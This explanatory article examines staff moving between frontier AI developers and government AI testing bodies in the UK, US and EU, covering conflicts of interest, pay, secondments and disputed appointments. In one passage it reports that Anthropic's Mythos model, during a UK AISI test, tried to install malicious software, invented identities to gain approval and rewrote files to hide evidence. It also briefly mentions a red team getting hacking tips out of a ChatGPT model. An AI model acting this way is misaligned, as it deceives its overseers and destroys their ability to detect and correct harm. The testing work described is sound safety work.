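# Staff movement between frontier AI developers and government AI bodies

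## The bodies involved and the kinds of staff movement

Governments have set up specialist bodies to test advanced AI models, advise ministers on the risks and prepare international talks. Many of the people with the skills for this work learned them at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff therefore move in both directions between developers and government. Movement between government posts and the companies those posts oversee or deal with is usually called the revolving door.

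Paul Christiano has moved in both directions. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later became head of AI safety at the US government's testing body. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the body, described his job as designing and conducting tests of frontier models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's company, while he was still a senior technical adviser in government. According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself in his government role from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

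### The government bodies

In this field, an institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and advises government on their risks. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025 to reflect a narrower focus on weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime. In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department that had housed it. The government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as set out in *Machinery of Government changes*. A press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, specified that it would sit in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines No. 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, attends Cabinet.

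At the end of November 2026, the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed that month's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The letter's web page still names the abolished department as the institute's parent, so the government's announcements are a better starting point for checking the institute's status.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is well funded compared with its peers. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's staff test leading models before and after release, brief British and allied policymakers, and research safeguards.

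These bodies do not decide whether a company may release a model. Unlike a regulator, the UK AI Security Institute neither approves nor bans models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. It also depends on developers for access. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied, in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. By October the institute again had early access to major US models, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In the same article, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out that the government's latest plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

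The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The US centre, to use one label for all three, got its present mandate with the first change of name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats almost word for word the list of duties in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, with "SI" in place of "AI".

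Under that mandate, the centre is the federal government's main point of contact with industry on testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assesses foreign systems for weaknesses and hidden functions. It also represents the United States abroad, "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It has no power to stop a release either.

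The US centre has a small budget and unsettled leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST, became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* The centre still had no permanent head in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

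Unlike its counterparts in London and Washington, the European Union's AI Office has legal powers over developers. It sits in DG CONNECT, the European Commission's technology department. It does not license models before release, but under the AI Act it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and require corrective measures. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its global annual turnover, so an official's decision can directly cost a company money.

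These bodies meet in an international network that governments agreed to form at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya. The network compares methods and runs shared tests, but makes no binding rules. In July 2025, members ran a joint exercise on how to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps without constant instruction. In December 2025, the group took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with UK AISI as coordinator.

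### The kinds of movement

The simplest kind of movement is a permanent hire, in which a person resigns from a developer and takes a government job. UK AISI has filled some of its most senior posts this way. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, listed as chief scientist in mid-2026, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People hired this way have no formal tie to their old employer, though they may still hold shares in it and have to keep its information confidential.

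A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works for one organisation while keeping a job, or a right to return, at another. The home employer may keep paying the salary, or the host may reimburse it. A developer's employee on secondment to an institute is due to return to the developer, on a date that both the employee and the company know.

Part-time advisers have a looser connection with government and often hold other posts at the same time. When Leung gave up her full-time roles, she became vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, and also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). An externally funded fellow may work full time in a government office while a foundation, university or other outside body pays the salary.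 The main questions about such a fellowship are where the funder's money comes from and whether the funder chooses the fellow or the subject of the work.

Finally, a former official may join a developer as an employee or take a seat on its board. Directors owe the company duties even though they don't do its daily work. A person can also join a developer while still holding a public post. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the minister whether any conflict would be too great for recusal to manage.

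Real careers mix these types, as Christiano's does, and a job title is a poor guide to the risk. Better guides are who pays the person now, who paid them before, who might pay them next, and which decisions they can affect.

### Why the movement causes concern

Someone who joins a government AI body from a developer may favour their past employer. The plainest reason is financial, since a researcher who still holds shares in the developer gains if a government test does the company no harm. Loyalty to former colleagues can have the same effect, and so can habit. Someone who has spent years in one company's safety team will tend to find that company's way of classifying risks natural, and may build it into a government test without intending a favour. Recusal does little about bias from habit, because the choice of method affects every company whose models the institute tests. A person who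 left on bad terms may instead be biased against their former employer.

An official may also favour a possible future employer. This incentive begins before any move and does not require an offer, or even a conversation. A tester who hopes to work at a developer in two years might soften a finding or drop an awkward question. Outsiders see the job announcement but not the decisions that came before it, and they never learn of officials who favoured a developer but did not get a job there. Rules on entry, such as requiring officials to sell shares, do not address this problem. The usual response is to restrict what officials may do after leaving.

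Both worries contribute to a larger one, regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it deals with. The revolving door is only one possible route to capture. UK AISI needs developers' consent to see unreleased models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them whether or not any of its staff have worked in industry. The word "capture" fits the US centre badly, because its published duties include shielding American technologies from foreign regulation, so it is following its instructions when it helps American companies. In either country, a lenient report would not be enough by itself to show that staff ties were the cause.

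Officials who cannot block a model can still make decisions that benefit a developer. They choose which models to examine first, which dangers to look for, what result counts as alarming, what to publish and what to tell ministers. Where developers' commitments are voluntary, these choices make up most of the outside scrutiny that a state provides.

The opposite worry is that a state without such people cannot check what developers tell it. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who looks only at the final booking may count it as a success even though the full record of the agent's steps contains a serious mistake. Reading such records well takes experience of how these systems go wrong, and much of that experience is inside the companies. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*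 reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, told an interviewer that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". The task force was still considering how the government could verify that work.

UK AISI's work provides some evidence that a skilled public body can make its own discoveries about AI models. According to Eastern Eye, in one test Anthropic's model Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to win approval for its actions and rewrote files to hide the evidence, all without specific instructions to do so. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. This is a good reason to employ capable testers, but a weaker reason to hire them from developers in particular, because the account does not distinguish what former developer staff contributed from what colleagues with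 other backgrounds did.

It is hard to say how far a government could manage without former developer staff. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column sympathetic to the institute, describes technical staff from AI safety organisations, academia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut to join. The state already recruits at a disadvantage, and a ban on former developer staff would shrink the pool of candidates. A ban would not necessarily keep industry out either. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the first AI czar and the senior AI policy adviser of Trump's second term, were venture capitalists. The Associated Press notes that their expertise was in technology investment rather than the technical evaluation of models.

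This matters more in international talks, where a few specialists draft the passages that determine what an agreement covers. Suppose governments agree to test "frontier models" before release. That commits them to nothing specific until someone defines the term and specifies the test. A definition based on the computing power used in training will cover some companies and exempt others, and one based on test scores will cover a different set. Ministers cannot easily rewrite such a passage late in a negotiation, and many delegations have few experts of their own to consult. Japan's institute has employed about 23 people, and South Korea planned for at least 30 when it set up its own.

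The same small bodies often test AI models and work on international testing methods or standards. UK AISI tests models and coordinates the network in which governments compare testing methods. The US centre evaluates American systems and is also tasked with securing American dominance of international standards. Other delegations can allow for a national interest that a government has published, but they can allow for a drafter's shareholding or job prospects only if someone discloses them.

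## Recruiting former developer staff into government institutes

An institute that needs someone to test a frontier model can hire a person who has worked on such models at a developer, or one who has never worked for the companies it tests. Former developer staff can usually start useful work sooner. Outsiders raise fewer doubts about bias but may never have seen an unreleased model. Pay, security clearance and ministers' preferences also narrow the choice, and any of them can decide it before the recruiter compares candidates.

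### Where the expertise sits

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a late-2025 report from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), concluded that the overwhelming majority of US technical expertise in AI sits outside the federal government, most of it in private companies. LawAI researchers had interviewed current and former US officials and outside experts about how the government could bring in AI specialists during a crisis. One interviewee described the US centre as the government's leading group on AI assessment. It had slightly more than 20 staff at the time, while frontier developers employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security.

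The researchers call their map a best guess. Companies are reluctant to disclose who works on what, and the government keeps no full list even of its own specialists. They looked only at US citizens, because crisis work would often require a security clearance. They also had in mind people who would serve for days, weeks or a few months. A recruiter filling a permanent post can wait longer for the right person and may rank the sources differently.

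As a group, developer staff have the widest range of skills, from interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to running deployed models securely, and they have worked with the systems most likely to cause trouble. They are also the hardest group to recruit, because they are expensive, often own shares in their employer, and in many cases are foreign nationals who cannot get a US security clearance.

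Universities have deep knowledge of subjects such as robustness and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified. Doctoral students and recent graduates seldom have shares to give up, and breaks in the academic year leave time for government work. LawAI's main reservations are that university researchers are scattered across many departments and are less used to working under operational pressure. Being less used to pressure matters a good deal in an emergency but much less in a testing programme planned months ahead.

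The non-profit evaluators do the work most similar to an institute's. METR, for example, develops standard tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research and FAR.AI study how to keep advanced systems under control. Their staff expect lower pay on average than developers' staff, and LawAI thinks they may be more likely to be US citizens, because small organisations find it harder to sponsor visas. But the evaluators are few, and they are not wholly independent of developers. The Associated Press points out that companies can limit outside evaluators' access to models or stop using their services.

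National laboratories and federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and RAND, already employ many people with clearances. LawAI considers the research centres the easiest source for the government to draw on in the near term. One interviewee thought that the Energy Department's laboratories had more AI expertise than people realised, although they too had trouble recruiting. The laboratories also have long experience of nuclear, chemical and biological threats. They have a link to one developer, OpenAI, whose models they have used under a partnership.

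Institutes also need expertise that a developer background does not supply. To find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, a tester has to get the model to answer, and then a biologist has to judge whether the answer would work in a laboratory. LawAI's interviewees said that people with first-rate knowledge of both AI and a field such as biology or cybersecurity were exceedingly rare, so an institute will normally have to build a team that combines former developer staff with specialists in those fields.

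### What governments and developers pay

UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a standing invitation to researchers who work on the control of AI agents, gives a salary range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. Each salary consists of a base and a technical allowance. The allowance is ordinary pay, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. The last column of the table applies that rate.

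| Level | Salary | Base salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |

The allowance lets the institute pay well above the usual civil service rate for a grade without raising pay for everyone else in that grade. At the top level, it makes up almost half the salary. The posts are also outside the government's normal pay framework for digital specialists, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

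American agencies can hire specialists in several ways, each with its own pay rules. LawAI reports that outsiders appointed as experts or consultants could be paid at most about $163,000 a year in 2025, while top researchers at frontier developers can earn pay packages of seven or eight figures.

A researcher at the bottom of that range has a package worth $1 million a year. UK AISI's highest salary is about $193,000 at an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, or $222,000 with the pension contribution. The researcher would give up roughly $778,000 a year by joining UK AISI, or $837,000 by taking an American expert appointment at the pay ceiling. Over two years, the losses would be about $1.6 million and $1.7 million. A researcher on $10 million a year earns 45 times the British package and 61 times the American one.

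These figures are for the most sought-after people. An ordinary engineer at a developer earns less than $1 million, so the gap is smaller for most candidates. Much of a developer's pay may also be in shares, which can lose value and which, unlike a salary, complicate a move into government. The American figure leaves out federal benefits. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap for a senior researcher.

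Neither UK AISI nor the US centre could match top market pay on its present budget. A hundred researchers on $1 million each would cost about £75 million, more than UK AISI's annual budget of £66 million. At the institute's own top rate, they would cost less than £17 million, including pensions. The US centre's entire $10 million budget would pay for ten researchers at $1 million each, with nothing left for computers.

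An institute therefore has to recruit on other grounds. UK AISI offers researchers access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish, direct influence on policy and no pressure to ship a product. These appeal most to people who already believe the state should play a larger part in AI safety, so the institute's recruits are likely to lean that way.

### How UK AISI built its staff

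Geoffrey Irving had led teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind when he joined the institute in April 2024. *Why I joined AISI* gives two main reasons for his move. He thought that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI, and that market forces pushed even well-meaning companies to put speed before caution. He believed governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices, but only if somebody explained the risks to them. He also thought he would have more influence in government, because few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. All but one of the many people he consulted advised him to go.

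Irving adds a more personal reason. Safety research inside a developer also speeds up AI development, and although he believed the benefits often outweighed this drawback, the argument made him uneasy. In government, he felt confident that his work did good overall.

Irving's account is a recruitment piece that ends with an appeal to other researchers to apply, but it is useful evidence about the kind of bias a former developer employee might bring. Irving left industry with doubts about the incentives of all the leading companies, and a developer could reasonably worry that such a person would be too harsh. He also brought his research interests with him. When he asked what he would work on if others were already handling model testing, he filled a whiteboard with topics. He went on to spend most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to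 use. A new chief scientist with a different background might have chosen different topics.

Jade Leung came to the institute from a policy role at OpenAI. Capacity Media's *Ex-OpenAI exec named UK Prime Minister’s new AI advisor* reports that she was head of research and partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, before spending just under three years at OpenAI, first as a governance and policy adviser and finally as governance lead. By August 2025 she had been the institute's chief technology officer for nearly two years, so she joined at about the time the government founded it.

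That month the prime minister, then Keir Starmer, also made her his AI adviser. The official notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), said that she would report directly to him and to the technology secretary and would divide her time between No. 10 and the institute. Her task was to help Britain "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts of transformative AI". She therefore had a senior role in testing OpenAI's models while advising the prime minister on how the country could benefit from such models. Holding both roles would call for care even if she had never worked at OpenAI, because an adviser who is supposed to help the country benefit from AI has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that provide it.

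The AI Security Institute's *About* page said in mid-2026 that its more than 100 technical staff came from industry, universities and non-profit laboratories. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, counts about 100 employees in all and says some came from the intelligence agencies. The two counts do not quite agree, and neither source breaks the total down by previous employer, so outsiders cannot work out from them what share of the testers used to work for the companies they test.

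The same newspaper report describes a different kind of recruit, Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. He leads the institute's red team, which attacks AI models to find weaknesses. His team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. His case suggests that an institute can sometimes hire people this capable before a developer does. The team's success also depended on conditions that a recruiter cannot create alone, including colleagues to learn from and regular access to the models.

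Applicants for technical posts at the AI Security Institute submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, according to its *Careers* page. A coding test gives candidates without a famous employer a chance to show their ability. LawAI's interviewees complained that American agencies, by contrast, often screened for traditional credentials, which LawAI notes may exclude some capable independent researchers who have only a bachelor's degree.

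UK AISI can also recruit abroad more easily, because it hires people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsors their visas. National security vetting is harder for these recruits, because the two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from California may be able to start an ordinary post quickly but have to wait two years before seeing classified evidence about the threats under study. British candidates from universities or the intelligence agencies do not face this delay.

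By late November 2026 the institute listed Irving as its former chief scientist, and Leung had left her full-time posts. Both had stayed for more than two years, long enough to build teams that could continue without them. The US centre's directors did not stay that long.

### The American appointments of 2024

In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named five people to the leadership of the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. Paul Christiano, the only one of the five known for his work at a frontier developer, became head of AI safety. Adam Russell, from a research institute at the University of Southern California, became chief vision officer, and Mara Quintero Campbell, a Commerce Department official, took charge of operations. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, joined as a senior adviser, and Mark Latonero moved from the White House to run international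 engagement.

He had left OpenAI three years earlier and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. A recruiter who looked only at his latest employer would therefore have missed his connection with OpenAI. He was also a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the board of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, until he stepped down to take the government job.

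The best-known objection to his appointment concerned his association with effective altruism rather than with either company. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has devoted much money and effort to preventing an AI catastrophe. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees opposed his expected arrival because they feared this outlook would damage the agency's objectivity, and that some had threatened to resign. They also reportedly complained that the department had rushed the appointment, but Raimondo went ahead with it. VentureBeat relied on anonymous sources, so it is hard to tell how many employees shared these objections.

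The complaint about his outlook needs a different answer from a complaint about shares, because recusal cannot remove an outlook. An agency can limit the effect of such views by hiring people who disagree with one another and by publishing its test methods so that outsiders can criticise them. The complaint about haste was easier to answer, since the department could have explained how it chose him.

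Other governments have recruited the heads of these bodies from outside frontier AI developers. The first head of the EU's AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, was a long-serving European Commission official. Akiko Murakami, the first director of Japan's institute, came from the insurer Sompo Japan and had earlier worked at IBM. Singapore put its institute inside a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, while Canada and India relied heavily on academic partners for research. These examples concern leadership and institutional design, so they don't show where technical staff below the leadership came from.

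### Collin Burns and the turnover at the US centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the US centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. There are two accounts of how the replacement came about.

In one account, Burns held the post and then lost it. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign, and that they removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he lost the post after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The Associated Press also reported that he was hired and fired within days.

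In the other account, Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, attributes this to unnamed sources. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. A note on the article says that an earlier version had said Burns would leave the centre. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), published when Fall resigned in July, repeated that Burns had still been in onboarding.

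The accounts overlap more than they seem to. A new official can spend the first four days on paperwork, and a department that ends the process on the fifth can call it a change of plan. The Commerce Department had a reason to prefer that milder description. But the later reports by SAN and the Associated Press don't count as two further confirmations, since both outlets may have relied on the Post's original story. Neither the speed of the change nor Burns's past at Anthropic is in dispute, but it remains unclear whether he ever formally took office.

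An official who has taken office may have seen companies' confidential test results, and owes duties of confidentiality as a result, while someone whose appointment lapsed during onboarding may have seen none. Whether someone took office also affects the count of directors. SAN described Fall as the third AI testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, and MeriTalk called him the second director to resign in three months. Both counts treat Burns as having held the job.

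At the time, the administration was publicly quarreling with Anthropic. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a risk to the national security supply chain. Yet while one part of the government would not accept Anthropic's former employee, the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos Preview, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites.

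A careful ethics official could have advised against appointing Burns on conflict-of-interest grounds. The centre's director oversees tests of Anthropic's models, and in June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign access to two of them. A director who still owned Anthropic shares, or who had helped to build those two models, should not have advised on that order. The centre has about 20 staff and tests models from only a handful of companies, so a director who has to avoid one of the largest may not be able to do the job.

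None of the published accounts reports such an examination. MeriTalk and SAN relay the explanation that Burns was removed because he had worked for Anthropic, while the Commerce Department cited only a change of direction. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, whose models the centre also tests, but nobody gave that as a reason to remove him. A concern about past employment at a company under test would have applied to both companies, so the focus on Anthropic suggests that officials were asking whether Burns was politically acceptable.

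A conflict check compares a candidate's interests with the decisions they would make in the job. It covers shares, rights to return to a former employer, recent work and close relationships, and the same questions apply to candidates from any company. A candidate with a conflict may still be approved on condition that they sell an asset, avoid certain files or wait. A test of political acceptability depends on whether the government of the day trusts the candidate, and the result is normally yes or no and can change overnight. If the Pentagon and Anthropic had settled their dispute a week later, the political objection to Burns would have faded, but any shares he held would still have been a conflict.

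Governments are entitled to apply a political test to some posts. The head of the US centre carries out the administration's policy and represents it abroad, and a president may reasonably want someone he trusts. The case for such a test is much weaker for technical staff. If an agency turns away engineers because their last employer is out of favour, it loses the people who best understand that employer's models, just when the government is most suspicious of them. It also gives other candidates a reason to stay away, because a researcher at any developer can see that a quarrel between their company and the White House might end a government job within a week.

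The centre's later leaders came from outside the frontier developers. Fall was a science administrator, and Arvind Raman, the acting director, had been dean of engineering at Purdue University before he took charge of NIST, as NIST (2026) announced in July. Neither had the problem of a developer background, but Fall did not stay, and Raman also has to run NIST, a much larger agency.

Control of the centre has been shifting. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to an unnamed Commerce official, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had asked two White House officials six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been in about April, the month Burns joined and left. The centre also stopped publishing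 its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The effect of any one appointment is difficult to separate from these other changes, but a candidate giving up a developer's salary would still notice the changes. The centre cannot offer high pay, and for now it also cannot offer a settled chain of command or the prospect of publishing.

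### Checks before an offer

A sound appointment begins with a written list of the decisions the new official will make, so that the recruiter can identify which of them require experience inside a developer. Designing a test of how a model behaves during training may well require it. Judging a biological threat or managing a budget does not, and for those posts a candidate from a university, laboratory or intelligence service brings fewer complications.

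Next, the institute should check the candidate's interests before making an offer. The recruiter needs a full employment history, including board seats, trusteeships and advisory work, because Christiano's case shows that the latest employer may be the least informative entry on a CV. The candidate should also declare shares and other financial ties, any right to return to an old job and any recent work on models that the institute is likely to test. An ethics official can compare this declaration with the list of decisions and work out how much of the job the candidate could still do if they had to avoid one company altogether. A junior tester may be able to do nearly all of it, but a director may be able to do too little, and both sides should find that out while the candidate still has another job.

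Somebody with technical knowledge has to assess the candidate's skills. LawAI found that federal hiring managers often lack the knowledge to do this, and it recommends that agencies employ recruiters who have it. A manager who can't judge the work will tend to rely on the employer's name, which favours people from developers regardless of merit. The British practice of setting practical tests is a reasonable safeguard, as long as the candidate's former colleagues do not mark them.

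Agencies should start vetting early. In the United States, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Even the faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months. LawAI suggests that agencies run their suitability reviews in parallel and make more use of interim clearances. Until vetting ends, the agency should tell the candidate plainly which parts of the job they can't yet do.

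If a post needs political approval, the recruiter should get that approval in writing before the candidate resigns from any current position. Burns's time at Anthropic was already known, and the White House could have objected to it before the department chose him. The minister or official who refuses a candidate should record whether the reason is a conflict of interest or a lack of political confidence. Reviewers can then check a claimed conflict against the candidate's declaration and see whether the agency has treated candidates from other developers the same way.

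## Secondments, part-time posts and funded fellowships

A researcher who will not resign from a developer may still agree to a year's secondment, which gives the government skills it could not afford to hire. During that year, though, she remains employed by a company whose models her host institute may test.

### How a British secondment works

A secondment begins with a written agreement between the two organisations. The UK's digital secondment scheme brings technologists into the civil service for six to twelve months. A company puts forward a person or a role and negotiates terms with the department, according to Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024). Applicants declare their outside interests, including shares, previous jobs and any overlap between their two roles. The department may need approval from the Civil Service Commission or a Treasury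 minister.

Secondments to the UK civil service of up to two years are exempt from the rule that jobs must be filled by open competition, according to a standard agreement reproduced in Law Insider's *Inward secondment agreement template* (2020). UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised such a post in 2024 as a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months and labelled it "not fair and open".

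The secondee normally stays on the company's payroll and the department reimburses the company, plus VAT because the government is buying a service. *GovXchange programme hosting a secondee*, the Civil Service's guidance for a similar exchange with local government, allows the two sides to agree on full, partial or no reimbursement. Some schemes cap the amount. The prime minister's office, No. 10, reimburses the employers of its innovation fellows up to £85,000. If a developer lent No. 10 a researcher on £250,000, it would have to cover the other £165,000 itself. The government would save money, but it would also be accepting a favour from a company that it may later have to criticise.

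The host department gives the secondee day-to-day instructions, sets her objectives and reviews her progress, as it does for any other member of the team. Her employer keeps in regular contact and discusses her career with her before the posting ends. A secondee from an AI company can therefore be discussing her next promotion with that company while she tests AI models for the government.

Secondees must not disclose confidential information from the posting, during it or after they return, and they are subject to the Official Secrets Act and the Civil Service Code. These duties protect documents and test results much better than they protect what a tester learns on the job, such as which behaviours alarm the institute and which it tends to miss. A tester who discloses nothing confidential can still return better able to prepare her employer's next model for examination. *DSIT opportunities*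 (2025), a notice from the trade association techUK for 25 part-time placements in the former science and technology department (DSIT), promised employers a benefit of this general kind, saying that secondees would return with "new insights, connections, and strategic experience". Eight of the placements that DSIT (2025) listed that year were in AI.

A secondee returns to her employer when the secondment ends. Because she has a right to return, she does not need to look for her next job while in government. This benefits the government by giving her less reason to seek the approval of other companies, but it also gives her a strong reason to avoid displeasing her employer.

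The usual check on departing officials is also weaker for secondees. The Business Appointment Rules can restrict their work for up to two years, but Government Digital and Data tells employers that secondees returning to their previous role will not normally need to apply under the rules, because the secondment agreement should already have dealt with the risks. Managing those risks therefore depends heavily on an agreement that the parties sign before they know which models the institute will test that year.

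### The American and European routes

The United States has several partial equivalents. The table compares them with the British secondment and the EU's scheme.

| Route | Who can lend the person | Who pays | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK inward secondment | Any employer, including a company | Usually the employer, which the department reimburses | Up to two years without open competition |
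| US special government employee | Any employer | Government, the employer or both | 130 days in any 365 |
| US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, among others | Negotiable | Two years, with one extension of up to two more |
| US Tech Force | Partner companies | Government, while company shares may continue to vest | One to two years |
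| EU seconded national expert | Mainly public administrations | The home employer, with an EU allowance | Normally four years in total |

A special government employee is a federal employee who performs temporary duties on no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. That allows 26 weeks of full-time work, or two and a half days a week for a year. Before the employee starts, the agency must estimate in good faith how many days she will work. If she unexpectedly works more than 130 days, she keeps the status until the 365-day period ends, when the agency must reconsider it.

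Special government employees, unlike ordinary federal employees, may accept outside pay for their government work. LawAI points out that they can collect their regular company salary for days when the government also pays them. They are still subject to the criminal law against taking part in matters that affect their own or their employer's finances.

The agency also needs a legal power to appoint the person, because the status alone does not provide one. It can appoint someone from a company as an expert or consultant, but an expert may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do. The US centre's regular employees test models, so it could more easily use this power to bring in a specialist for an unusual problem than to add another tester.

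The Intergovernmental Personnel Act comes closest to a British secondment. The agency and the lending organization sign an agreement and decide how to share the costs. The person must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days. Either side can end the assignment early, and it ends automatically if the person leaves the lender. The act excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations, which are companies with a stated social purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it cannot lend staff this way. LawAI thinks OpenAI might qualify because it combines a nonprofit with a business, but that would depend partly on which of the two employed the researcher. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR can take part. LawAI has suggested that Congress open the act to companies with AI security experts, with safeguards against undue influence.

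The EU also favours public employers. A seconded national expert works for the European Commission while her home employer, usually a national ministry or agency, continues to pay her. The Commission can make an exception for an independent university or a non-profit research organisation. The AI Office can therefore take a tester on secondment from a national institute, but a developer's employee would normally have to resign and apply for a job. She would then have no right to return to the developer, which would leave the AI Office with one fewer conflict of interest to manage, since it can fine her former employer.

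### Tech Force and unvested shares

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the US federal personnel agency, launched US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists for work on government software, data and AI. Most recruits are early in their careers, but technology companies also agreed to supply experienced managers, who take leave from their jobs and become full-time federal employees. MeriTalk's list of initial partners includes OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic.

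According to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025), OPM director Scott Kupor said at the launch that these managers would not have to sell their shares. That did not resolve the problem of unvested equity, the shares an employee has been promised but does not yet own. Staff usually lose these shares when they leave a company, and if the shares continued to vest during a government posting, they might count as illegal outside pay. The 130-day exception did not cover Tech Force postings, which last one or two years.

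The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel answered a question from OPM in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026). Section 209 makes it a crime for an outsider to pay a federal employee for government work, and for the employee to accept. The office looks for an intentional, direct link between the payment and the government job. It considers how closely the company deals with the agency, whether the employee could help the company, and what the company says the payment is for. It also considers whether other evidence points to a different motive, whether people outside government get the same benefit, and whether the payment depends on government service.

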